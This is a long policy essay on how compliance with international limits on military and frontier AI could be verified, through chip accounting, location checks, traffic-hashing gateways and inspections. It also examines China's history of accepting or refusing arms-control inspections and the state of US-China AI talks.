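*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. According to the paper, each of the six could eventually provide evidence of compliance on its own, but states will probably be able to get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

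*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers more than chips. It lists 28 methods, including ways to detect secret projects and monitor research organisations.

### Counting chips and finding the buildings

Chip accounting starts with each state declaring its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors then compare the declaration with production and sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those were comparable to H100s, they would be enough for about 60 clusters the size of Meta's.

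Satellites can help find undeclared sites, but only large ones. A building with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building that small. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be better at finding them than public research suggests.

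Counting chips by country can also mislead. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that both buyers have Chinese owners, so China might be able to use chips that never leave the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that restricted chips turned up in China, though Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket".

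### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its own location. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres:

*300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km*

The owner can make the chip seem farther from the server by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. An owner who wanted to cheat would instead try to extract the chip's secret key, so that a different machine near the server could answer for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting this key as the main security problem.

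The method is cheap by the standards of arms control. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put the cost at under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives less than $1 million in total over several years. Both cite the same earlier study, so at least one seems to have misread it. Even the higher figure is small compared with the price of a large data centre.

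Engineers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. American lawmakers have proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks to stop chips being smuggled to China. The US chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing from Nvidia in writing, but the working prototype supports the claim that location checks are feasible.

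### Sending inspectors

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres now, mainly to count chips and check serial numbers. They would also need to switch machines on and test them, because serial numbers can be copied. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers.

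Avellar and Grunewald also suggest choosing chips at random and telling the owner to send them to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had sold the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. Inspectors would not have to travel, and the checks would cause the owner little disruption, since data centres already replace faulty chips. They designed the method for American export controls, but treaty partners could adapt it.

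### Checking what the chips are doing

A chip that has stayed in the right building may still be used for forbidden work. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a gateway on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. As in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme for drones, the gateway would hash the data, the operator would keep the data, and auditors would later check a random sample. Here, the checks would take place at a secure facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, a random sample of 3,200 records would give auditors a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

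Auditors could check that the operator has described its work honestly by running some of it again in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. They would then add up the chip-hours the verified work required. For example, a cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If auditors could verify 7 million, the 200,000 left over would be about 1% of what Meta used in those 54 days. But a state could combine leftover hours from many sites, because developers are getting better at training one model across distant data centres.

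Auditors might be able to detect AI training from power use and network traffic, without seeing any code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software trained on such signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. However, the operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work.

Counters built into chips could measure the work directly, but chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. A secure add-on for existing chips might be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one in under two years, but in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed such devices among ideas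 without working prototypes.

### A data centre compared with a drone

These methods depend on size, and a drone's target-recognition model needs very little compute. YOLOv8n is a small public model that finds objects in images. Its developer, Ultralytics, says it needs about 8.7 billion arithmetic operations per image. At 30 images a second, a one-hour flight would take:

*8.7 × 10⁹ × 30 × 3,600 ≈ 9.4 × 10¹⁴ operations*

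Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer suitable for drones, can perform up to 40 trillion operations a second on 15 watts or less. On paper, YOLOv8n would use less than 1% of that computing capacity, so a much larger model would also fit.

Training the model takes more computation than running it, but still not much. Suppose engineers show it 100,000 pictures of vehicles 500 times each, and each showing takes three times as many operations as running the model once. The table compares the total number of operations with thresholds for large models.

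| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Train a model at the level where EU law presumes "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ |
| Train a model at the lowest monitoring threshold in recent treaty proposals | 10²² |
| Train the drone's model | about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Run the drone's model for one hour | about 9.4 × 10¹⁴ |

A drone could fly for ten billion hours before its model used the number of operations in the first row. The second row comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, would also require monitoring of any cluster of 16 or more H100s. Even under that proposal, engineers could train the drone's model thousands of times before reaching the threshold. Training it once would probably take only a gaming computer and a few days.

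### What could this show about the PLA?

Compute monitoring would be most useful for very large models that the PLA trained for intelligence or command. China and the United States could agree that any such model must pass a test before a headquarters uses it. The test might measure, for example, how often the model reports a missile attack when its sensors disagree. Auditors could then check that the developer had tested the same model it trained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes limits on military use among the rules its methods could support.

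The PLA may not train many frontier models. Its published AI contracts are on average far too small to pay for one, although classified projects may be much larger. The PLA could also adapt an existing model with far less compute. Some Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A headquarters could install one on a few of its own servers, and inspectors at the company's data centre would see only the original civilian training.

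The PLA could rent civilian data centres too. If auditors found a company training a model to recognise vehicles in satellite images, they could not tell from the calculations whether the customer planned to study traffic or select targets. They would need to know who the customer was, but a military supplier could order through another company. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that both companies have ties to sanctioned Chinese military suppliers.

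None of these methods would show whether a human approves an attack, because that depends on the drone's control software and its crew, not on how a company trained its recognition model.

### Beijing's dispute with Nvidia

In mid-July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed this less powerful chip to comply with American export rules. On 31 July, China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks". Citing unnamed American experts, the regulator said Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and switch them off remotely. It also pointed to American lawmakers' demands for tracking, which at the time included the Chip Security Act. The regulator also asked for supporting documents,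 according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025).

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that a built-in remote switch would be "a gift to hackers". It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a back door and turned out to have serious flaws. Nvidia did not object to optional monitoring software that customers knew about and controlled.

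The regulator's claim and Nvidia's denial partly concern different things. A chip can answer location requests without having a remote off switch, and Nvidia's later work on location checks does not show that the H20 had a back door. But China has reason to worry that location checks could lead to a remote off switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals to disable chips whose location nobody can confirm, and the American bill is meant to keep chips out of China. A tool that the United States developed to enforce export controls would be a poor starting point for mutual verification.

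By 12 August, Chinese authorities had discouraged a range of companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). If the PLA follows the same policy, American location checks will be least useful for its computers, which matter most to military verification.

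Huawei and other Chinese companies design their own AI chips, and an American company cannot install tracking software on those. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories or their production records to count them. Whistleblowers might reveal a hidden cluster, but someone who told foreigners about a PLA project would risk a long prison sentence or execution.

### Equipment that neither side has to trust

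China would have similar worries about an American monitoring device in one of its data centres, and the Pentagon would feel the same about a Chinese one. Examining the device first would not remove these worries. A 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found that no single technique can reliably rule out that a highly capable opponent has sabotaged a chip's design or manufacture.

Their gateway avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. At a Chinese data centre with American inspectors, it would work roughly like this:

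1. An American processor hashes the data entering and leaving the cluster and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, through an optical fibre.
2. A passive splitter, which divides the light and runs no software, gives the Chinese operator a copy of everything on that fibre. The operator can check that nothing but correct hashes is leaving.
3. A Chinese device evens out the timing of the hashes, so that the American processor cannot hide a message in the gaps between them. A second splitter lets the Americans check that this device has not changed the hashes.
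4. The gateway also replaces parts of the outgoing data that could carry hidden messages with random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

American data centres could use the same arrangement with the roles reversed. The gateway sits outside the chips, so it should work with Huawei's as well as Nvidia's, and China would not have to install American tracking software. But auditors might need the same type of chip, or software that imitates it, to repeat a calculation exactly.

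Nobody has built the full gateway yet. The team has run a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. Specialists would then have to try to defeat it. The gateway would not stop the operator from getting data out in other ways, such as through a hidden radio or signals sent along the power lines, so those would have to be blocked separately.

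The biggest known gap is that a model can give slightly different answers to the same question, and an operator could hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Auditors could close most of this gap if models gave exactly repeatable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes this possible for one of its large models, reportedly with little loss of speed.

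## Would China accept inspection?

Foreign inspectors have visited chemical sites in China about 700 times, and officers from Russia and Central Asia have inspected PLA border units for more than two decades. But China has never let outsiders inspect its nuclear forces, and it has not offered to let them examine its military AI. In general, it has accepted inspection when other powers accepted similar checks and the inspectors stayed away from its most important weapons.

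### Chemical plants

China was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 on-site inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to its State Council Information Office. That is about 25 a year, and China says no other member has received more. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives a total of 710 by March 2025. The numbers are high partly because China has the world's largest chemical industry. China (2025) also told other members that it pays more than 20% of the budget of the OPCW, the treaty body that sends the inspectors.

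Many of the other 193 inspections up to 2024 were probably at sites holding chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned in China during the Second World War. Japan has to destroy these weapons, and China wants the OPCW to supervise the work more strictly. These inspections put pressure on Japan, so China has an obvious reason to welcome them.

Routine inspections cover sites that China has declared. Inspectors could visit an undeclared military laboratory only through a challenge inspection, which no member has ever requested. Despite hundreds of routine visits, the US State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance, because of Chinese research on drugs and toxins with possible military uses.

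### Civilian reactors and test-ban stations

In September 1985 China surprised delegates at the IAEA's annual conference by saying it would open some of its civilian nuclear plants to inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China was the last of the five acknowledged nuclear powers to make such an offer, and the Soviet Union had recently received its first inspection. The terms are in the IAEA's *Agreement of 20 September 1988*. China later accepted an additional protocol, which widens the agency's access to information and sites. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China completed the legal steps for its protocol in early 2002, before any other nuclear-weapon state.

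The nuclear powers choose which sites to offer for inspection. In 2019 the IAEA's list for China had one power reactor, one research reactor and one enrichment plant, according to Hiroshima for Peace, although China had more than 40 power reactors by then. The list for the United States had one storage site. These short lists are weak evidence of reluctance, because the IAEA has little reason to spend its budget checking civilian plants in countries that already have nuclear weapons. China has not published the size of its civilian plutonium stock since its figure for 2016, which is stronger evidence of reluctance.

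China also hosts monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which it signed in 1996 but has not ratified. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, has certified six of the 12 facilities planned in China, according to its *Country Profiles*. It certified the first, in Lanzhou, in December 2016, 20 years after China signed. The stations detect signs of explosions far beyond China's borders, so they help monitor other countries as well as China.

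A dispute in early 2026 showed how such monitoring can help an accused country. The United States alleged that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, replied on 6 February that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this statement five days later to rebut the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

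JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) quotes further detail that Floyd gave on 17 February. The stations had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, well over 100 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site. He said the data alone could not confidently establish their cause. Inspectors might have learned more, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and that cannot happen until China, the United States and several other countries ratify it.

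### Russian officers and PLA border units

The closest precedent for inspecting the PLA comes from China's northern and western borders, where Chinese and Soviet troops fought in 1969. Talks on reducing forces there began in November 1989, according to the FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan continued the talks and, as a joint party, signed two agreements with China.

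Qin, Arystanbekova and colleagues (1996), in *Letter dated 13 May 1996*, sent the first agreement to the UN. It covers a zone of 100 kilometres on each side of the border and sets these rules:

- By 15 December each year, each side tells the other how many troops and major weapons it will have in the zone on 1 January.
- Each side gives at least ten days' written notice of an exercise there with more than 25,000 people.
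- A side that holds an exercise with 35,000 or more people must invite observers. The other side can send up to six, who follow the host's rules about where they may go.
- If one side doubts that the other is complying, it can ask for an explanation. The other has seven days to answer, or two in an emergency.

Under the 1996 agreement, the side under suspicion could invite its neighbours to visit the place in question, but only "at its own discretion". The agreement therefore relied mostly on self-reporting and consultation.

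The second agreement, signed in April 1997, added limits and a right to inspect. Each side could keep up to 130,400 military personnel and 3,900 tanks in the zone, according to the treaty text in zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*. The agreement also limited armoured vehicles, artillery, tactical missile launchers, combat aircraft and helicopters. Once the reductions were complete, each side could apparently inspect the other twice a year on each of the border's two sections, and the host could postpone a visit only for reasons beyond its control.

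Those quotas would allow eight inspections a year in total. China Daily's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017) reports that the two sides carried out more than 140 in about two decades, or about seven a year, so they seem to have used almost their full quotas. The article, which came from the PLA's own newspaper, also reports that they kept their forces below the limits.

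The inspections are still going on. On 2 and 3 June 2026, a PLA team visited several Russian military facilities, including an air defence missile unit (Shi, *Chinese military team inspects Russian bases as Putin hails ‘natural allies’*). The Russian army said the Chinese officers had confirmed that Russia was fully meeting its obligations. In April, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called the agreements "a successful example" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter*, 2026).

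China and Russia are close partners today, so neither has much to gain from accusing the other. The agreements were more demanding in the 1990s, when the two countries' hostility was still a recent memory. Negotiators took about seven years to finish the second agreement, and the governments released few details when they signed it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Presidents Sign Border Agreement* (1997).

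The limits also left out the weapons that mattered most. Russian government experts said at the time that they would not affect strategic missile forces, long-range aviation or the navy (Business Standard, 1997). The text also seems to exempt areas around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, two Russian cities near the border. Because the parties promised to keep the data confidential, other governments have to take their word for the results.

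### What China has refused or put off

China has consistently refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal. It says the countries with the largest arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive reductions", and that other nuclear powers should join "when conditions are ripe". It has not said how far the United States and Russia would have to cut. IFSH (2020) published the views of an American, a Russian and a Chinese expert. All three wanted three-way engagement to begin, but they expected that many options for three-way arms control would have to wait.

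The difference in size between the two nuclear arsenals gives China a serious argument. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, while the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 in 2024. But the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was a little over 200. In April 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still wrote that China had always shown "the utmost restraint" over the size of its nuclear forces. Nobody outside China can check its warhead numbers directly.

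Even talks without inspectors have proved fragile. Chinese and American officials held arms control consultations in November 2023, but in July 2024 China suspended plans for another round, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later Xi and Biden made their statement in Lima about human control of nuclear weapons. China was evidently willing to make a promise about nuclear weapons while refusing talks in which officials might have discussed how to carry it out.

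In 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty that would ban states from placing weapons in orbit, and they revised it in 2014. The draft left verification to a possible later protocol. The two governments had argued that verification in space was too difficult to settle at the start. American officials objected that the draft put off verification and did not ban building missiles that can hit satellites from the ground. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in 2007.

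China takes the opposite position on biological weapons. In its 2025 white paper, the government called for a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with "an effective verification mechanism". Negotiators came close to agreeing on a protocol in 2001, but the United States rejected the draft that July. The Bush administration argued that it would not catch cheats and would endanger defence and commercial secrets.

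The American rejection meant that China never had to decide whether to admit inspectors under the final text. Supporting a protocol has required nothing of China since then. The same is true of its support for an "internationally verifiable" treaty to end the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, which states have not begun to negotiate in earnest. The American position on biological weapons may be changing. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

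### What the accepted inspections have in common

| Subject | Do others accept similar checks? | What stays closed | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | Yes, all members of the treaty | Undeclared sites, unless another member requests a challenge inspection | Accepts |
| Civilian nuclear sites | Yes, though each nuclear power chooses its own sites | All military nuclear sites | Accepts |
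| Nuclear tests | Yes, many countries host stations | The test site itself, until the treaty is in force | Hosts stations but has not ratified |
| Border forces | Yes, with equal limits for both sides | Strategic missiles, long-range aircraft and the navy | Accepts |
| Nuclear arsenal | The United States and Russia did until recently | Very little, if the checks resembled New START's | Refuses until larger arsenals shrink |
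| Weapons in space | No agreed checks exist | Everything | Wants a treaty first and verification later |
| Biological weapons | Nobody, since the protocol failed | It would depend on the protocol | Supports verification |

Every inspection that China has accepted was reciprocal, but reciprocity alone is not enough. China refused to discuss mutual nuclear inspections. A country with a few hundred warheads depends heavily on hiding them, so it would lose more than the United States if inspectors learned where they were.

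China also likes to work through the UN and large treaties, where it can present inspection as a duty that every country shares. The border agreements show that it can accept inspection without an international organisation. Five governments inspect each other with their own officers, and Chinese diplomats still praise the agreements thirty years later.

The best explanation for China's record is that it accepts inspections that expose little of its military. Inspectors count tanks near the Russian border, far from the coast opposite Taiwan, where China's leaders expect the greatest danger. The biological protocol is the only apparent exception, because a thorough one could give inspectors access to military laboratories, but China's support for it remains untested.

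The parties also need something definite to inspect. In 1993 China and India agreed to reduce their forces along their disputed border and to work out verification later. They never agreed where the line between their forces ran, so neither could show that the other had too many troops on its side. In 2020 soldiers from both countries died in a fight there. An agreement on human control of weapons would fail in the same way if each government used its own definition of human control.

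If China follows this pattern, it will resist inspection of its armed drones, which would probably be important in a war over Taiwan, and resist inspection of nuclear command even more strongly. Training records or exercises far from the coast would be less sensitive.

### Does openness favour the stronger side?

Chinese officials and strategists have long argued that transparency puts the weaker side at a disadvantage. A strong army can deter an enemy by displaying its weapons, but a weaker army may do better to keep the enemy unsure of what it has. China's State Council Information Office wrote in a white paper that nuclear transparency should "take full account" of each country's security environment. Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control supports part of this view, since inspections can reveal weaknesses as well as violations.

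Military AI gives China a further motive for secrecy, because an army that hopes to surprise its rival has good reason to hide its progress. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan describes Chinese analysts who see AI as a historic chance to "overtake on a curve", meaning to pass a leading rival while the technology is changing.

But mutual inspection could also help the weaker side. If the United States leads in military AI, Chinese inspectors would learn more from American systems than American inspectors would from Chinese ones. The argument for secrecy becomes less persuasive as the PLA catches up. China says its nuclear forces are too small for inspection, but that argument would be hard to make about drones because China is the world's largest manufacturer of them.

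### An army that answers to the Party

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The commission has its own auditors and disciplinary inspectors, and they can be ruthless. In October 2025 the authorities announced that the Party had expelled nine senior officers, including one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. But the auditors and inspectors mainly pursue corruption and disloyalty, and they report to the same leadership that commands the PLA.

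No court, parliamentary committee or newspaper in China can independently demand a drone's test results. In the United States, congressional committees can question generals, and the Government Accountability Office regularly publishes reports on weapons that don't work as promised. Foreign inspectors could use reports like these to decide what to examine, but they would have no comparable starting point in China. A Chinese officer who knew of a violation would also have nobody independent to tell.

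However, centralised power could make an agreement easier to carry out. If Xi decided to admit inspectors, no legislature or court could stop him, and the PLA has carried out the border inspections that an earlier Chinese president agreed to. An American president needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, and China has since waited for the United States to ratify it first.

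Chinese secrecy laws are a more practical obstacle. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers even unclassified documents and data related to "national security and interests." Under the 2021 data security law, the Central Military Commission writes the rules for military data. A programmer who answered a foreign inspector's questions about a targeting system could face prosecution.

The government can make exceptions when it wants to. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a national office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology now handles the convention's daily work, with help from provincial agencies and some at the city and county level. That ministry also oversees much of China's technology industry, so China could build on this system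 if it agreed to inspections of civilian AI companies. The PLA is outside the ministry's control and would need a separate arrangement.

### Civilian companies with military customers

For more than a decade China's leaders have promoted "military-civil fusion", a policy of helping the PLA draw on civilian companies and universities. The contracts that CSET studied suggest that an inspector tracing a drone's targeting software to its source might go from an army base to a private company and then to a university laboratory.

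A company that writes software for Chinese weapons would worry about its trade secrets, as chemical companies did before the OPCW began its inspections. It would also worry about sanctions. Evidence that a weapon kept a human in control might include the company's name, and the United States could then restrict its access to American technology. In its white paper, the Chinese government already accuses some countries of using nonproliferation as a reason to "sever industrial and supply chains".

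An agreement could bar governments from using inspection findings for sanctions or export controls. Chinese companies might not trust this rule, because the US government could say it had learned the same facts from another source. The agreement could reduce the problem by limiting inspections to military sites and letting the army remove suppliers' names from the records, although this would make it harder to check where an update came from.

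The United States also mixes civilian and military technology. Palantir, the company behind Maven, sells software to hospitals and banks. American companies would resist Chinese inspectors at least as strongly, and they could sue the government.

### China's arguments and the replies

Geopolitechs summarises the reporter Jin Liang's account of why neither power signed the A Coruña declaration. The account is unofficial, but it fits what Chinese diplomats say elsewhere.

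Jin wrote that the declaration had no mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that developed military AI first. This would be a strong objection to a limit on capability, which could preserve those countries' lead. But a requirement for human approval would restrict the leading country as much as the others, and perhaps more, because it has more autonomous systems.

He also argued that some provisions could contain ideological bias, and that China prefers multilateral rules. China has a reasonable complaint if Western governments write the text and then invite others to sign. But China also abstained on the UN's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. If the forum were the main problem, China could have used its vote at the UN to support the rules it prefers.

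Jin's most important argument is that rules on military AI are hard to verify. He compared the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would be better off if all complied, but each fears complying alone. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) had also cited the problem of monitoring compliance, and called an agreement on controlling algorithms unlikely given the state of relations between the major powers.

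The incentive to cheat is a good reason not to rely on an unverified promise, but it doesn't justify giving up on verification. In a prisoner's dilemma that continues for years, countries can cooperate if each can see when the other cheats and respond. China could support verification research and joint trials without agreeing to admit inspectors to any base.

Finally, Jin argued that AI changes much faster than diplomats can write rules. Software updates can invalidate an inspection within days, but a rule that a person must approve each attack would not have to change whenever a better model appeared. Countries can also amend treaties, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did in 2019 when they added a family of nerve agents to its lists. China amended its own list the next year.

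Chinese experts who favour cooperation have also been cautious about inspection. Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University, makes eight recommendations for reducing the dangers of AI in nuclear crises in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. He wants China and the United States to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons, consider promising not to attack AI systems in each other's nuclear command, and explore a ban on uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. None of the eight involves sending inspectors. He also calls for more unclassified research on what "meaningful human control" means in practice, which inspectors would need to judge compliance.

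### What would the United States open?

China would have little reason to admit inspectors if the United States refused to do the same. The United States has opened sensitive sites before, including missile and submarine bases that Russian officers visited under New START. But the 1998 American law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president block any inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty gives members no such right, and other countries could use the American law to justify their own refusals.

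American law would also make it harder to show American military AI to the PLA. Since 1999 Congress has barred the Pentagon from military exchanges that would create a security risk by exposing PLA officers to certain subjects, including nuclear operations, surveillance, joint combat operations and experiments with new ways of fighting. A visit to an American drone unit or a headquarters that uses Maven would probably involve several of these subjects, so Congress might have to change the law first.

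Chinese inspectors would also want to see the American forces they consider most dangerous, many of which are in Japan or elsewhere in the Pacific. The host governments would have to agree. This problem is manageable, because Soviet inspectors visited American missile bases in five Western European countries under the INF Treaty.

American opposition to binding rules, most recently at the CCW conference in November 2026, is harder to overcome. Jin argues that Washington wants to preserve ambiguity about autonomous weapons and prefers to write rules with its allies. The first claim is somewhat unfair, since the Pentagon publishes its policy on autonomous weapons and China does not. The second has more support, although the United States endorsed the Seoul blueprint alongside many countries that are not its allies.

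The Chinese government also points out that the United States has left arms control treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. American officials answer that Russia had violated the INF Treaty and that China, which never belonged to it, was free to build the missiles it banned. Even if the withdrawal was justified, China could reasonably worry that American inspectors would learn its secrets and that the United States would then abandon the agreement. Some of those secrets could stay useful to the United States, because an army can change its codes after inspectors leave but cannot easily redesign all its drones.

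### Inspectors who might be spies

China's suspicion of American accusations stems partly from a 1993 incident, when the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship could not dock for weeks before China agreed to a search in a Saudi port. Saudi and Chinese inspectors, with American advisers, found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, and Chinese officials still cite the case as an example of American bullying.

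The search cleared China, and the seismic data later helped to clear it of the alleged nuclear test. But the search also showed Chinese officials that a false accusation could force them to accept an inspection, with no consequences for the accuser. They would probably want any agreement on military AI to penalise frivolous accusations.

The United States used UN inspections to spy on Iraq, which gives China another reason for concern. In its white paper, China complains of long-standing foreign espionage and cyberattacks. Inspectors who read a weapon's control program would be unusually well placed to spy, and Washington would have the same fear of Chinese inspectors.

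Cold War governments faced a similar risk. Each assumed that some of the other's inspectors worked for intelligence agencies, so it escorted them and limited their equipment. Both sides accepted the remaining danger because in return they learned about an arsenal that could destroy them. Chinese and American leaders have not shown that they consider military AI dangerous enough to accept the same risk. In his Lieber Institute article, Mako thought that China would move towards stricter rules only under outside pressure, and he saw no realistic prospect of such pressure.

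## What could a first arrangement include, and who would run it?

The United States and China could discuss a first arrangement in the official AI dialogue they set up in September 2026. They also agreed that month to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification, so an arrangement would have to add it.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

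American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no joint results. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to restart talks at a summit in Beijing two years later. Former officials argued that the talks would reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities to Washington, which also gives China a reason to say little.

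On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Within a week both governments had announced the dialogue and the channel. In the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". This difference could affect what the channel covers, because few people would describe the small program a drone uses to recognise tanks as super intelligence.

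Neither government has said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chinese negotiators wanted to settle some of this at the next round, in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, says they hoped to discuss a shared definition of "major risk", deadlines for reporting, what information to share, and what to do if one side fails to report. Agreeing on consequences for failing to report would go further than setting up a hotline.

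Progress since then has been slow. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that the two sides had held technical talks but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). On 24 November, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the November round as scheduled. It is unclear whether that round took place.

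An incident channel would not be verification, even if both governments used it often, because each would decide what to report and neither could look for incidents the other had left out. A year without alerts could mean that nothing had gone wrong or that a government had not reported an incident. Bessent also described the channel as covering each side's AI models, so a drone that attacked the wrong vehicle might not count as an incident.

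Another problem is that the talks involve trade officials, who don't command drones. The September talks took place within the two countries' trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The armed forces have a separate project, a memorandum on crisis communication that they agreed in September to conclude "as soon as possible", Xinhua reported. By mid-November, divisions within the Trump administration were slowing it down, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Tserkovny (2026) in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*.

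A channel also works only if the other side answers. The Pentagon and the PLA have had a direct telephone link since 2008. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked for a call and his Chinese counterpart declined.

### What the unofficial talks have produced

Scholars and former officials can discuss military AI more freely than diplomats can. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led it at first. In 2020 they published essays together that described discussions about which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how humans should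 supervise such weapons.

The two institutions have also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary matters because the two governments already use "nuclear command" differently, and they could sign the same sentence about human control but mean different things by it.

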